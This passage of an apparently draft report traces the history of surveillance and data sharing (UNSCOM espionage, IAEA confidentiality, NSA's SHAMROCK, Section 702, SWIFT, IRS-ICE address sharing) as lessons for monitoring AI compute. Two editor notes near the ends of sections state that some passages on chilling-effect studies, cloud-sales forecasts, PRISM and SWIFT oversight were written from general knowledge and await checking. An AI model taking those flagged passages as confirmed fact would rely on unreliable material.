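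These messages were valuable to US military planners but generally had nothing to do with banned weapons. One inspector said that UNSCOM had no interest in the troop rotations of an Iraqi army corps. Gellman's sources said that Washington told neither Ekeus nor his successor, Richard Butler, and that the CIA informed only their American deputy, Charles Duelfer. Duelfer did not return the newspaper's calls. According to the sources, the United States wanted its own source in case UNSCOM stopped working as it had.

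Gellman relied on anonymous officials and on documents about the operation. The US government declined to confirm or deny his story, although it had confirmed the earlier reports about the scanners. Ekeus doubted the story because the relays stood in the open and Iraqi technicians often took them apart. Even so, the story is detailed, and government spokesmen who had recently denied such spying would not repeat their denials.

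The officials had considered the risk that discovery would discredit international arms control, but judged discovery unlikely. They seem to have been too optimistic. Some of UNSCOM's own technicians noticed unexplained bursts of radio traffic when American spy planes flew over. An Iranian agent in Baghdad also noticed encrypted transmissions and reported a suspected American operation to Tehran. British intelligence intercepted that report and asked the NSA for an explanation in May 1997, but did not get one.

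UNSCOM withdrew its staff from Iraq in December 1998, just before the United States and Britain bombed the country, and Iraq then barred inspectors from returning. The first spying reports came in January 1999, so they did not cause the ban, but they made it much harder for UNSCOM to go back. Iraq had complained of espionage for years and now appeared to have been right. The Arms Control Association wrote at the time that the reports might have fatally undermined the commission's credibility. Russia called for UNSCOM's abolition, and inspectors looking for banned weapons did not return to Iraq until November 2002.

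The relays may be the most useful part of this history for compute monitoring. Iraq and UNSCOM had both agreed to a camera system, but neither could be sure what else its installers had put in the boxes. A government that let a rival's engineers install monitoring devices in its data centres would face the same problem, and so would a neutral inspectorate that borrowed the devices.

### UNMOVIC

In March 1999 a UN panel under the Brazilian ambassador Celso Amorim recommended that future inspectors be UN employees wherever possible, and that monitoring serve only the Security Council's resolutions. Springer, in *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*, links both recommendations to the spying reports. The panel proposed a system that would be, if anything, more intrusive than UNSCOM's.

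The Security Council replaced UNSCOM in December 1999 with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC). The UN employed UNMOVIC's inspectors directly and paid them from Iraq's oil revenue, so their own governments no longer paid their salaries. UNMOVIC's chairman, Hans Blix, a former head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, accepted tips from intelligence services but refused to give them intelligence in return. The separation was incomplete because UNMOVIC still used American U-2 spy planes for aerial photographs, which the United States almost certainly saw.

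UNMOVIC carried out more than 700 inspections in Iraq between late November 2002 and March 2003. It found some empty chemical warheads and some missiles that exceeded the permitted range, and it supervised Iraq's destruction of most of the missiles. It found no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons and no sign that Iraq had restarted its programmes. But Iraq could not account for everything it had once possessed, so Blix did not declare it free of such weapons.

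After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group, a large American-led team, searched the country. Duelfer, the former UNSCOM deputy, led its final phase. The group found only old, scattered chemical munitions. Its 2004 report concluded that Iraq had destroyed its chemical stockpile in 1991 and had no active nuclear-weapons programme, though Saddam Hussein hoped to revive his weapons programmes once sanctions ended. UNMOVIC had come much closer to the truth than the American and British governments, which had asserted that Iraq possessed weapons of mass destruction.

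The staffing rules deserve only part of the credit. Iraq admitted UNMOVIC under threat of invasion, and UNSCOM had found and destroyed a great deal despite its entanglement with the United States. Still, the evidence suggests that inspectors can do accurate work while refusing to trade intelligence. They also need to be able to check the intelligence they receive. In early 2003 the International Atomic Energy Agency obtained documents that purported to show Iraq buying uranium from Niger, and its analysts soon established that they were forgeries. The invasion went ahead anyway, because the inspectors' independence did not constrain governments that preferred their own intelligence.

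### Confidentiality and managed access

Permanent inspectorates have written rules for protecting secrets. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, has a confidentiality annex that applies to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), whose inspectors visit both chemical plants and military sites. The OPCW may request only the information it needs and must grade that information by sensitivity. Staff sign secrecy agreements that continue for five years after they leave. The director-general can discipline an employee who leaks and, for a serious breach, waive the employee's immunity from prosecution. A separate commission handles disputes over leaks. But the convention exempts the organisation itself from liability when its staff break the rules.

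The convention also lets any member demand an inspection of any site in another member's territory. To make that acceptable, it provides for managed access, which lets the host protect secrets unrelated to the inspection. The host may remove papers, cover equipment, log off computers, and restrict chemical analysis to testing for banned substances. It may also limit inspectors to a certain number of rooms, which they choose at random. It must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that whatever it has hidden is not being used to violate the convention.

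Managed access is a practical response to the trade-off between detection and secrecy that Coe and Vaynman describe. Nobody knows how well it would work in a serious confrontation under the convention, because no member demanded a challenge inspection in the first 25 years. It works best when inspectors can see the evidence without seeing the secret. They can count AI chips in a rack with the screens off, but they cannot learn much about a training run that way, so people proposing AI agreements look for technical methods of checking the work without revealing it.

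The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has decades of experience balancing inspection against states' need for secrecy. States may withdraw some nuclear material from inspection for permitted military uses such as submarine fuel. The agency's statute forbids staff to disclose industrial secrets and other confidential information. States can also reject individual inspectors. Those that have accepted the Additional Protocol, which gives the agency wider access, can request managed access to protect commercial secrets or information that would help others build weapons.

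The IAEA also uses outside laboratories, and AFTAC has belonged to its laboratory network since 1991. The IAEA limits what an analyst can learn by sending environmental samples under code numbers, without naming the country or the site. This data minimisation lets it use a military laboratory's expertise to measure the uranium in a sample without handing over the rest of the file.

### Iran's accusations against the IAEA

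Even with strict rules, a monitoring agency cannot easily prove that nobody has leaked. In June 2025 Iranian officials and news agencies accused the IAEA of passing confidential information to Israel, including the names of nuclear scientists. They relied on documents that Iran said its intelligence service had taken from Israel, which outsiders could not easily authenticate. On 13 June Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites and killed several scientists. Iran's parliament voted on 25 June to suspend cooperation with the IAEA, and the agency's inspectors left the country in early July.

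The IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, rejected the charge that the agency had served Israel, and said that the decision to attack was political and had nothing to do with its reports. The accusation is hard to assess from outside. Israel had penetrated Iran's nuclear programme by other means, most famously when it stole a large part of the country's nuclear archive in 2018, so it did not need the IAEA to identify scientists. But the agency's restricted reports on Iran go to its member governments and regularly reach journalists within hours, and secrecy agreements with inspectors do not prevent information from getting out this way.

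Unlike UNSCOM, which lost its credibility after detailed reports of real spying, the IAEA lost access over a charge that Iran had not publicly proved. Losing access still did serious damage, because in the autumn of 2025 the agency could no longer verify the location or condition of roughly 440 kilograms of uranium that Iran had enriched close to weapons grade.

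## The US military, the NSA and civilian data, 1967–2014

In the 1960s the US Army and the NSA gathered information on Americans, most of whom did not know about it and so could not object, as governments can to arms inspectors. Congress responded with laws in 1974 and 1978. A different dispute began in 1984, when President Reagan gave the NSA a leading role in securing civilian agencies' computers.

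### Files on protesters and copies of telegrams

The Army's programme started in 1965 as preparation for riots, according to The American Scholar's *Spies Among Us*. It grew to cover clergymen, politicians and civil-rights workers, and the Army shared its findings with the FBI, the CIA and local police. In January 1970 Christopher Pyle, a former captain in the Army's Intelligence Command, exposed it in the Washington Monthly.

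Senator Sam Ervin's Subcommittee on Constitutional Rights then struggled for more than two years to obtain the records. Its *Army Surveillance of Civilians* (1972) found that almost every major Army unit in the United States had its own files on civilian politics. One headquarters in Texas reported having the equivalent of 100,000 cards on "personalities of interest". Agents had infiltrated civilian groups, and some reports covered people's finances, psychiatric records and sex lives.

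The Church Committee, a later Senate inquiry led by Frank Church, investigated the intelligence agencies as a whole. Its report, *Intelligence Activities and the Rights of Americans* (1976), estimated that the Army had collected information on about 100,000 Americans and a similar number of organisations, from the right-wing John Birch Society to the NAACP, a civil-rights group.

The Army gained little from its files on civilians. Most of the reports described peaceful, lawful activity, so they were no use to a commander dealing with a riot. The Army's general counsel called the files "the most worthless damn things I had ever seen", and the Defense Department ordered their destruction.

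Ervin blamed civilian officials for the programme's growth. Pentagon civilians had issued vague orders during a crisis, each level of command expanded the orders it received, and secrecy kept superiors from reviewing the results. The Army was under civilian authority throughout, but the civilians wanted more information and had no routine way to check how the Army was collecting it.

The NSA's largest programme of this kind, code-named SHAMROCK, depended on private companies. In August 1945 an Army signals agency asked the international telegraph companies for access to foreign governments' messages. The companies' lawyers advised that this would be illegal in peacetime. According to the Church Committee's *Supplementary Detailed Staff Reports on Intelligence Activities and the Rights of Americans* (1976), the companies agreed anyway, provided that the Attorney General promised to protect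 them from lawsuits and the government tried to make the operation legal. Officials renewed the assurances in 1947 and 1949, and the committee found no evidence that the companies sought them again.

SHAMROCK lasted until May 1975. Three companies supplied copies of millions of telegrams, and in the later years NSA analysts reviewed about 150,000 a month. The NSA said that it had originally wanted the enciphered telegrams of certain foreign targets. But it had access to virtually all the international telegrams that Americans sent through two of the companies, and it never told the companies that it was also analysing Americans' telegrams.

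From the early 1960s, other agencies gave the NSA "watch lists" of names to look for in the messages it intercepted. In 1967, at the Defense Department's request, the NSA expanded the lists to include Americans active in the anti-war and civil-rights movements. Between 1969 and 1973, it issued about 2,000 reports based on the American names. The agencies had been looking for foreign support for the activists, but the committee found no significant support.

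The Bureau of Narcotics and Dangerous Drugs also turned to the NSA. It wanted to listen to drug deals being arranged from public telephones in New York, but concluded that it could not legally tap them. In 1970 it asked the NSA to monitor the international links instead. This gave the NSA access to calls from cities all over the United States, whereas a wiretap would have covered a few phone booths. The bureau also gave the NSA the names of 450 Americans. The CIA began helping in late 1972 but withdrew within months because it decided that this was law enforcement. The NSA stopped in June 1973 for much the same reason.

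SHAMROCK is a good example of function creep in Koops's sense. The companies kept handing over the same telegrams and could not see that the NSA had changed what it searched them for. Cloud providers that sent customer records to a compute regulator would be equally unable to see such a change.

### What the Privacy Act and FISA left open

In April 1974 Ervin's subcommittee held hearings on a bill to restrict military records of civilians' beliefs, associations and political activities. Baskir quotes the objection that such a ban might infringe the military's own First Amendment rights in *Reflections on the Senate Investigation of Army Surveillance*. At the end of the year Congress passed the Privacy Act, which covers federal agencies in general.

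The Act's basic rule is that an agency may not disclose a record about an individual to anyone, including another agency, without that person's written consent. The Act also bars agencies from keeping records of how people exercise their First Amendment rights, and most of what the Army had collected was of this kind. The Air Force lists the exceptions to that ban in its rules: the person's permission, authorisation by statute, and authorised law enforcement.

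The consent rule has twelve exceptions. One lets employees of the same agency see a record if they need it for their duties. "Agency" can mean a whole cabinet department (APDU, 2026), so the FBI can pass a record to another part of the Justice Department without relying on the exceptions for outside disclosure.

The Privacy Act's most disputed exception, for "routine use", allows disclosure outside the agency. By law, the record's new purpose must be "compatible with the purpose for which it was collected" (Stuessy 2023, *The Privacy Act of 1974*). Agencies and the White House budget office largely decide for themselves what is compatible. Agencies must publish each routine use in advance, and APDU points out that the published wording then limits what they can legally do. But a record can lose protections once it leaves the agency.

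The Privacy Act would do little to protect a chip register because, like the EU's data-protection law, it covers individuals and not companies' chips. The Act would apply to records about a named person who rented computing power, but the Commerce Department could publish a routine use that allowed disclosure to an intelligence agency, and argue that national security was compatible with the purpose of export controls. That argument would be much harder to make for a register that Congress had set up only to enforce safety tests.

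As enacted, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA) generally required the government to get a court order to intercept communications, and to show probable cause that its target was a foreign power or an agent of one. Congress also repealed an earlier clause that had seemed to recognise a presidential power to wiretap for national security. The Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Authority to Conduct Warrantless Electronic Surveillance to Gather Foreign Intelligence Information* sets out which kinds of interception the law covered.

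Two parts of FISA's definition of electronic surveillance matter most here. One covered the deliberate targeting of a known American inside the United States, and would have applied to much of the watch-list activity. The other covered the interception, on American soil, of wire communications to or from anyone in the country. It would probably have applied to a programme like SHAMROCK, although the companies had handed over copies and the definition requires a surveillance device.

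FISA did not cover much of the NSA's ordinary work. The agency needed no court order to intercept a radio signal with one end abroad unless it was targeting a particular American in the United States. The Senate Judiciary Committee acknowledged that the bill did not deal with the NSA's international signals intelligence as the agency then conducted it, and left the matter to separate legislation. The NSA could therefore still pick up Americans' messages while looking for something else, a kind of collection the Church Committee had compared to a vacuum cleaner.

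The Defense Department adopted its own restrictions after the Army scandal, but the ACLU's *No Real Threat* describes how the Pentagon later misused a database called TALON despite them.

Both laws regulate the movement of information, and neither addresses dependence.

### Who should secure civilian computers

In 1983 Reagan watched *WarGames*, a film about a teenager who breaks into a military computer. According to Cold War Daily's *NSDD-145* (2016), which draws on a book by the journalist Fred Kaplan, Reagan described the plot to his advisers and asked General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether such a thing could happen. His question led to National Security Decision Directive 145 (NSDD-145), which he signed on 17 September 1984.

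By the early 1980s, computers and telephone networks were merging, and foreign governments were already exploiting them extensively. Many of the vulnerable systems were in civilian agencies. The White House responded in 1984 with a directive, *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security*. It required agencies to protect even some unclassified information, arguing that such information could reveal secrets once someone had put enough of it together.

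To deal with this, the directive set up several layers of authority.

| Body | Who led or staffed it | Its power over computer security |
|---|---|---|
| Systems Security Steering Group | The President's national security adviser in the chair, with cabinet members, the budget director and the director of central intelligence; the NSA's director as executive secretary | Oversees the policy and decides which computer standards the civilian bureau may issue |
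| Interagency committee | An assistant secretary of defense in the chair; NSA employees in the secretariat | Writes operating policies and guidance for agencies |
| Executive agent | The Secretary of Defense | Carries out the committee's policies and approves minimum standards |
| National manager | The NSA's director | Reviews and approves all standards, techniques, systems and equipment |
| National Bureau of Standards | The Commerce Department | Issues the standards that the Steering Group approves |

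The National Bureau of Standards, the civilian agency now called NIST, remained formally responsible for publishing federal computer standards, but it could publish only those the Steering Group approved. The NSA's director reviewed the standards and ran the group's business. The Commerce Department had one vote on the interagency committee. The directive gave seats on that committee to the Steering Group's members and added 14 others. Seven of the added seats went to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, the four armed services and the Defense Department's two intelligence agencies.

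The standards bound only federal agencies, but the directive required the bureau to write them so that private companies could easily adopt them. An NSA decision about a standard could therefore affect banks and manufacturers over which the agency had no authority.

The directive included safeguards. The NSA could not examine another agency's facilities without permission from the head of that agency. It also could not collect information about the agency's operations for purposes outside the directive, and it had to tell agency heads before monitoring their official communications. These were sensible limits on data sharing, but the NSA could still influence which security products a civilian agency used without access to its files.

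Civilians formally had final authority, since the Steering Group consisted of the President's senior appointees. But they would have had to judge technical proposals that the NSA had reviewed, using papers from an office that the NSA's director ran. A cabinet secretary who doubted a standard would have needed expert advice from elsewhere, but the directive made the NSA the government's focal point for the whole field. A compute regulator with an all-civilian board could end up in the same position if all its engineers were on loan from an intelligence agency.

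There was a good case for giving the NSA this role. It was already responsible for protecting the government's own communications, and its codebreakers knew a lot about how codes fail. Building a second centre of expertise in the Commerce Department would have taken time and money while foreign services went on intercepting communications. In *The Potential Impact of National Security Decision Directive 145 on Civil Agencies* (1985), the General Accounting Office, as the congressional watchdog was then called, described the directive as a positive step towards a policy framework for protecting sensitive information.

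The main objection is that the NSA's two missions conflict. One part of the agency protects communications and another intercepts them, so a weakness in a widely used product threatens the first mission but can help the second. A civilian agency that relies on the NSA's advice cannot easily tell which mission shaped that advice. Trust in the NSA was also low because SHAMROCK had ended only nine years before.

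The directive was also difficult to limit, because if harmless facts can become sensitive in combination, it is hard to say which facts are outside the policy. In October 1986 the Systems Security Steering Group's *National Policy on Protection of Sensitive, but Unclassified Information* (1986) extended the work to a category defined partly by not being classified. Daley makes a similar point about summary reports, and an intelligence agency could use it to claim a role in protecting a whole compute register, including the parts that contain nothing secret.

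Congress was meanwhile considering its own bill, the Computer Security Act. It provided for computer security standards, research and training, and required the operators of federal systems with sensitive information to draw up security plans. GAO told legislators in *The Computer Security Act of 1987* (1987) that NSDD-145 already addressed much of the bill's underlying purpose. The two sides largely agreed on what the government needed to do, leaving open who should do it, a question that arose again in 2026 over the testing of AI models.

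---

This note is for the editor. The section still lacks the Computer Security Act as passed, the 1989 memorandum, the Clipper chip, Dual_EC_DRBG and the 2014 outside review of NIST. The only source the research supplied on these is a summary of testimony on the 1987 bill. The brief requires dates and figures to be confirmed against primary sources, so I have not written about these topics from memory.

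## Bank, internet and tax records after September 2001

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, US intelligence agencies gained access to records that banks and internet companies had created in their ordinary business. In 2025 immigration officers also asked the tax authorities for addresses. The records already existed in each case, and the government mainly changed who could use them and why.

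| Records | Original purpose | Legal change | New users | Main safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank reports | Criminal, tax and regulatory investigations | A 2001 amendment adds intelligence work | Intelligence agencies | Statutory list of purposes |
| SWIFT payment messages | Payments between banks | Treasury subpoenas, then a 2010 EU–US agreement | US Treasury and the agencies it sends leads to | Europol's check of requests; overseers who can stop a search |
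| Internet messages | Private and business communication | A 2008 law drops individual court orders for foreigners abroad | NSA, CIA, FBI and National Counterterrorism Center | Yearly court approval; limits on searches for Americans |
| Tax records | Collecting taxes | A 2025 agreement relies on an existing exception | Immigration and Customs Enforcement | Conditions in the tax-secrecy law |

### Bank reports

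The Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 makes financial institutions keep records and report certain transactions, including suspicious ones, to the government. The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), an office of the Treasury, runs the database of these reports. The system works only if banks know who their customers are. Proposals for cloud providers to check their customers copy this system.

Congress originally justified the reports by their usefulness in criminal, tax and regulatory investigations. The USA PATRIOT Act, which became law on 26 October 2001, amended the U.S. Code's *Declaration of purpose* to also cover reports useful "in the conduct of intelligence or counterintelligence activities, including analysis" against international terrorism. According to the notes in the U.S. Code (2013), the change applied to reports that banks had filed before that date as well as to later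 ones, so an intelligence analyst could now use a report filed years earlier about a possible tax offence.

Congress made this change openly, so it does not fit Koops's definition of function creep very well. But Congress acted within seven weeks of the attacks, and people whose records were already in the database could do nothing about it. If a compute regulator had to delete customer records after a few years, a later amendment like this one could not apply to records already deleted.

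Congress replaced the purpose clause in January 2021. A provision on measuring the reports' usefulness, in the notes to the current U.S. Code, lists intelligence, defense and homeland-security agencies alongside police forces and financial regulators. Congress had created the reports for investigators half a century earlier, and it now expected defense agencies to use them too.

GAO found that by December 2018 FinCEN had given most federal and state law-enforcement agencies, and some local ones, direct access to the database. They searched it for about 133,000 cases that year, 31% more than in 2014. In a GAO survey of six federal agencies, 59% of personnel said they had used the data to start or assist new criminal investigations, according to American Banker's *Law enforcement needs better access to BSA reports, watchdog says*. These figures don't cover searches by intelligence agencies.

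GAO's main worry was that too few agencies used the reports. Twenty-one of the country's 50 largest police departments had no direct access, and GAO wanted FinCEN to help more agencies use the data. This was sensible, since banks spend a lot of money producing the reports, but it means that an audit can create pressure to add users to a monitoring system. A compute register that cost cloud providers a lot and helped only one small safety office would probably face the same pressure.

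After five decades of reporting, the government could count searches much better than it could measure their results. GAO's *Bank Secrecy Act* (2022) found that FinCEN received little data from law-enforcement agencies on how they used the reports or whether the reports affected the outcome of cases.

### SWIFT payment messages

SWIFT, a cooperative based in Belgium, carries the payment instructions that banks send each other. After the 2001 attacks, the US Treasury used subpoenas to obtain large sets of these messages from SWIFT's American computer centre. It searched them for signs of terrorist financing as part of its Terrorist Finance Tracking Program. The Treasury relied on existing powers and kept the programme secret, so most of the banks' customers learned of it only when newspapers disclosed it.

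The disclosure caused protests in Europe, and SWIFT later reorganised its computer centres so that messages between European banks were no longer stored in the United States. The Treasury then needed European cooperation, which gave the EU bargaining power that no individual bank customer had. In 2010 the two sides signed an agreement with much stronger controls.

The agreement restricts both the Treasury's requests for SWIFT data and its searches of that data. When the Treasury asks SWIFT for data, it must send a copy of the request to Europol, the EU's police agency, which checks that the request is necessary and as narrow as possible. SWIFT hands over the data only after Europol approves. To search the data, Treasury analysts must have a reason to link the subject of the search to terrorism, and independent overseers can question or stop a search as it happens. SWIFT appoints some of the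 overseers, and the European Commission appoints at least one.

The SWIFT overseers can see what is being searched for and can act before a search produces anything. This is a great improvement on SHAMROCK, in which the telegraph companies could not see what the NSA was looking for.

The two sides regularly review the agreement together. In the first review, the EU team met the overseers and concluded that the United States had put all the relevant elements into practice, in some cases going beyond what the agreement required. The team also wanted the authorities to publish more information. For the sixth review, Agence Europe's *Terrorist Finance Tracking, Commission “broadly” satisfied with EU-US agreement* reports more than 58,000 investigative leads between 2019 and 2021. EU countries used them in investigations, including some into terrorist attacks in the EU.

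That is roughly 19,000 leads a year, but a lead is only information that may help an investigator. The total does not show how many attacks the programme prevented, or how many of the leads investigators could have found elsewhere. The European Commission also based its favourable verdict on information from the Treasury and Europol, whose work it was assessing. The Commission says the review teams include representatives of two European data-protection authorities, which gives them some independence, but the Treasury takes part in reviewing its own programme.

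Europol's data-protection supervisors described a more basic problem in a passage that Statewatch's *EU* reproduces. They saw a "clear tension" between narrowing the requests and the nature of a programme that needs massive sets of data, mostly about people whom nobody suspects. Europol can insist on a narrower request, but one that is too narrow would prevent the Treasury from searching for connections it does not yet know about. Europol also has an interest in the outcome, because it can ask the Treasury to run searches and can receive leads from them.

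The overseers in the SWIFT arrangement are probably the more useful precedent for compute monitoring. A civilian regulator could keep the full register and let an intelligence analyst search it only while an overseer watched. That would avoid the bulk transfer, the part of the arrangement that Europol's supervisors found hardest to justify.

### Section 702 and searches for Americans

FISA, the 1978 law on intelligence wiretaps, generally required a court order for each target. In 2008 Congress added Section 702, which let the government collect from American companies the messages of foreigners abroad without individual orders. Once a year the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence submit to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court the categories of information they want and the rules they will follow. The court reviews these but does not approve individual targets.

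Analysts then choose targets and list their email addresses or telephone numbers, and internet companies must hand over the matching communications. The NSA calls this collection PRISM. The public learned of it when Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, gave documents to journalists.

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) estimates that the government had 349,823 targets under Section 702 in 2025, up from 268,590 in 2023. ODNI's *Annual Statistical Transparency Report Regarding Use of National Security Surveillance Authorities* (2026) puts the number of targets under the parts of FISA that require individual orders at 606. The difference gives some idea of how much more an agency can collect when a court approves its general procedures instead of each target.

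The targets are foreigners, but some of them write to Americans, and the agencies collect those messages too. The main dispute is over FBI agents' ability to search the stored messages for an American's name or email address without a warrant. The FBI receives data on only about 3% of the targets, those relevant to its full national-security investigations, but critics think it has searched that data far too often.

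*FISA Section 702 By The Numbers* also gives the FBI's figures, which fell steeply. The FBI's reporting year runs from December to November.

| Reporting year | FBI searches for Americans' data | Change from previous year |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 119,383 | |
| 2023 | 57,094 | −52% |
| 2024 | 5,518 | −90% |
| 2025 | 7,413 | +34% |

Congress tightened the rules in April 2024. FBI staff must now write down a justification and get approval from a supervisor or lawyer before they search Section 702 data for information about an American. They must also choose to include that data, because the FBI's systems may no longer search it by default. The law bans searches that look only for evidence of a crime, with exceptions for threats to life and for material that prosecutors must find or hand over in litigation. The Justice Department must audit every FBI search for an American's information within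 180 days.

The new law cannot explain the whole decline, because more than half of the drop in searches between 2022 and 2024 came before the 2024 reporting year began. ODNI attributes the lower numbers largely to technical and policy controls and to agents' caution in applying the reforms. Small procedural obstacles, such as having to select the data and explain why, probably prevented many searches that agents had never really needed.

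The counts are also imperfect. They cover distinct search terms, so an agent who searches for one person's name, passport number and two email addresses adds four to the total. If an agent runs 50 terms together and one belongs to an American, all 50 count. The Justice Department also decided later that using an FBI filter to narrow results to particular people was a separate search, which suggests that older totals may have missed some searches.

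Staff at the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), the government's independent watchdog for counterterrorism programmes, reported on the new rules in April 2026. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *A new report on section 702 of FISA* (2026), a post by a supporter of renewal, the staff found that the FBI had complied with the rules 98.5% of the time and that searches for Americans had helped to stop several threats to life and infrastructure. But they were concerned that agents might now be avoiding proper searches. The figures can't show whether this is happening, because nobody records the searches that an agent decides not to make.

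The restrictions fell mainly on the FBI. The CIA, the NSA and the National Counterterrorism Center together used 3,755 American search terms in 2023 and 7,724 in 2025, slightly more than the FBI that year. The agencies count slightly differently, so the comparison is rough. Still, a regulator that limited one agency's access to compute records would need to watch what the others did.

### New purposes and an expiry date

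While restricting the FBI's searches, Congress also broadened Section 702. The 2024 law added the international trade in illicit drugs, such as synthetic opioids, to the definition of foreign intelligence. The NSA had given up this kind of work in 1973 on the grounds that it was law enforcement. In February 2025 the court rejected the government's first request to collect information on drugs, because the NSA's and CIA's rules did not protect Americans' information strictly enough. It approved a revised version in April.

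The 2024 law also extended the duty to cooperate to service providers with access to equipment that transmits or stores communications, with exceptions for places such as hotels, homes and restaurants. The Justice Department assured PCLOB that it applies the change only to services that an earlier court ruling had unexpectedly excluded. But the wording seems broad enough to cover the operator of a data centre, and a later administration could apply it more broadly.

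Congress gave Section 702 an expiry date so that it would have to reconsider the programme every few years. After a series of short extensions, that date was 12 June 2026. The House had voted 235 to 191 in April to renew the law until 2029, but in June the Senate voted 47 to 52 against taking up the bill, according to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?* (2026). The main obstacle was disagreement over whether the FBI should need a warrant to search the collected data for Americans' communications.

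Collection has continued despite the lapse. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that existing court orders remain valid until they expire. Lawmakers have said that the court issued a one-year approval in March 2026, which the Brennan Center calculates will run until 17 March 2027. Companies that refuse to comply risk fines of $250,000 a day, according to KIOS's *A key U.S. spy tool has lapsed* (2026). In November the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, testified that the lapse had not substantially reduced collection, though he wanted a quick renewal in case companies began to refuse.

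Senior Democrats on the intelligence committees, Jim Himes in the House and Mark Warner in the Senate, pressed for renewal of Section 702 before the new Congress took office. Warner thought it could pass only as part of a larger bill. More than 25 civil-society groups opposed adding it to the annual defence bill, because legislators would have no separate vote on whether to require a warrant. Negotiators had not settled the question by 18 November, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026).

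If the orders expire without a new law, the government will generally have to seek an individual order for each target. Two Republican committee chairmen have asked the administration to identify alternatives and, if necessary, draft an executive order to fill the gap. An expiry date is still a useful safeguard, since it gave critics a chance to demand changes in 2024 and 2026. But a compute law with an expiry date would also have to specify when collection stops and what happens to the stored records.

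President Trump fired two members of PCLOB without cause, and they are challenging their dismissal (James 2026, *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog*). In November 2026 their lawyer told a federal appeals court that Congress had moved the board out of the President's executive office to make it independent (Mathur-Ashton 2026, *Privacy Board Dems Say Congress Blocked Firing By Trump*). If they lose, a President will be able to remove the people who check the intelligence agencies' work whenever their findings are unwelcome. A watchdog for compute monitoring set up under a similar statute would have the same weakness.

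### Tax records and immigration enforcement

Congress passed the tax-secrecy law after the Watergate scandal exposed how officials abused tax information under President Nixon. The law generally forbids the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) to share tax information with other agencies. One exception covers non-tax criminal investigations. The requesting agency must supply the taxpayer's name and address in writing, and the information may go only to officials "personally and directly engaged" in the investigation or a related proceeding.

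In 2025 the IRS agreed to share information with Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) under this exception. The deal led the acting head of the IRS to resign, according to FedScoop's *Appeals court gives OK to IRS to keep sharing information with ICE*. ICE then asked for the last known addresses of about 1.28 million people, and the IRS disclosed 47,289.

The Congressional Research Service's *Updates on Litigation over the IRS-ICE Information-Sharing Agreement* (2026) reports that IRS computers used names and taxpayer numbers to match about 90% of the records disclosed to ICE. They checked only that the address field contained a five- or nine-digit number, as a stand-in for a postal code, and did not compare ICE's address with the one on file. Some entries read "Unknown Address". The IRS later estimated that fewer than 5% of the disclosures were based on incomplete or insufficient addresses.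 A single ICE employee received all of the roughly 47,000 responses.

In February 2026 the federal appeals court in Washington declined to block the agreement. It held that the law probably lets the IRS disclose addresses in response to a valid request, because the exception does not treat a taxpayer's identity as specially protected information. In September a different panel of the same court upheld an order against the way the IRS had carried out the agreement. The IRS had not required a real address from ICE or limited the information to the officials working on each case.

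The Straits Times' *IRS under Trump unlawfully shared taxpayer info with immigration authorities, court rules* (2026) quotes Judge Cornelia Pillard's observation that the procedure "automates the review of millions of records without any individual review". The law's conditions are written for an investigator who already has a suspect and wants more information about that person. They are hard to meet for a million people at once, so they limit scale in practice even though the law sets no maximum number.

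The Washington order came in November 2025, after the IRS had already sent the addresses. In February 2026 a court in Massachusetts went further and forbade ICE and its parent department to look at or use what they had received. The government appealed, and the case was still open in September. All these rulings are preliminary, but the Massachusetts order addresses the harder problem of the copy the other agency already has.

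A compute law could similarly require an intelligence agency to name one customer, give a reason and identify the officer who would use the answer, which would make it hard to ask for the whole register. The IRS case suggests that someone outside both agencies should check requests before any data are shared, because the IRS accepted almost anything when it checked requests itself.

### Deterred readers and lost customers

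Monitoring can also do harm by changing what people do. The legal scholar Jonathon Penney compared views of Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects before and after Snowden's disclosures. Views fell sharply, and he did not find the same pattern in his comparison groups of articles. The drop suggests that some people avoided legal, harmless reading because they thought the government might be watching.

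Alex Marthews and the economist Catherine Tucker studied Google searches in several countries. They asked people to rate search terms by how likely each was to get someone into trouble with the US government. After the disclosures, searches for the terms with high ratings fell compared with the others.

Both studies compare behaviour before and after one event, so anything else that changed at the same time, such as news coverage that raised or lowered interest in terrorism, could have affected the results. Neither study could follow individual people, so someone who switched to a more private search engine would look the same as someone who stopped searching. The results are more convincing together because the studies used different methods and data from different websites. But both studies looked at individuals, and a company that rents thousands of chips may react quite differently.

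The American cloud industry kept growing after the disclosures, although industry analysts forecast that it would lose a great deal of business as foreign customers moved their data elsewhere. Some customers did become more cautious, and providers built more data centres abroad and encrypted more of their traffic. A few US companies now own most of the world's AI compute.

This suggests that customers put up with a risk of surveillance when the alternatives are worse or more expensive, although the companies might have grown even faster without the disclosures. Providers of AI compute may therefore lose few customers at first if intelligence agencies gain access to their records, and a government could wrongly conclude that the customers who stay have consented to it.

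---

The research contained nothing on Penney, Marthews and Tucker, the cloud-sales forecasts, or the origins of PRISM and the SWIFT programme. I wrote those passages, and the account of how Europol and the SWIFT overseers work, from general knowledge and the brief, so the editor needs to check them. Because the brief requires dates and figures to be confirmed first, I left out the studies' periods and effect sizes, the size of the sales forecasts and later cloud revenue, and the years of the two disclosures. I also left out the exact number of agencies that search bank reports and the number of searches the SWIFT overseers stopped.

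## The first proposals and rules for monitoring AI compute, 2018 to January 2025

Banks and tax authorities had kept their records for decades before security agencies asked for them. But records of AI compute barely existed outside cloud companies' billing systems until the 2020s, so the people who designed the first monitoring schemes could have decided from the start who would hold the data. Instead, they focused mostly on how little data a scheme would need.

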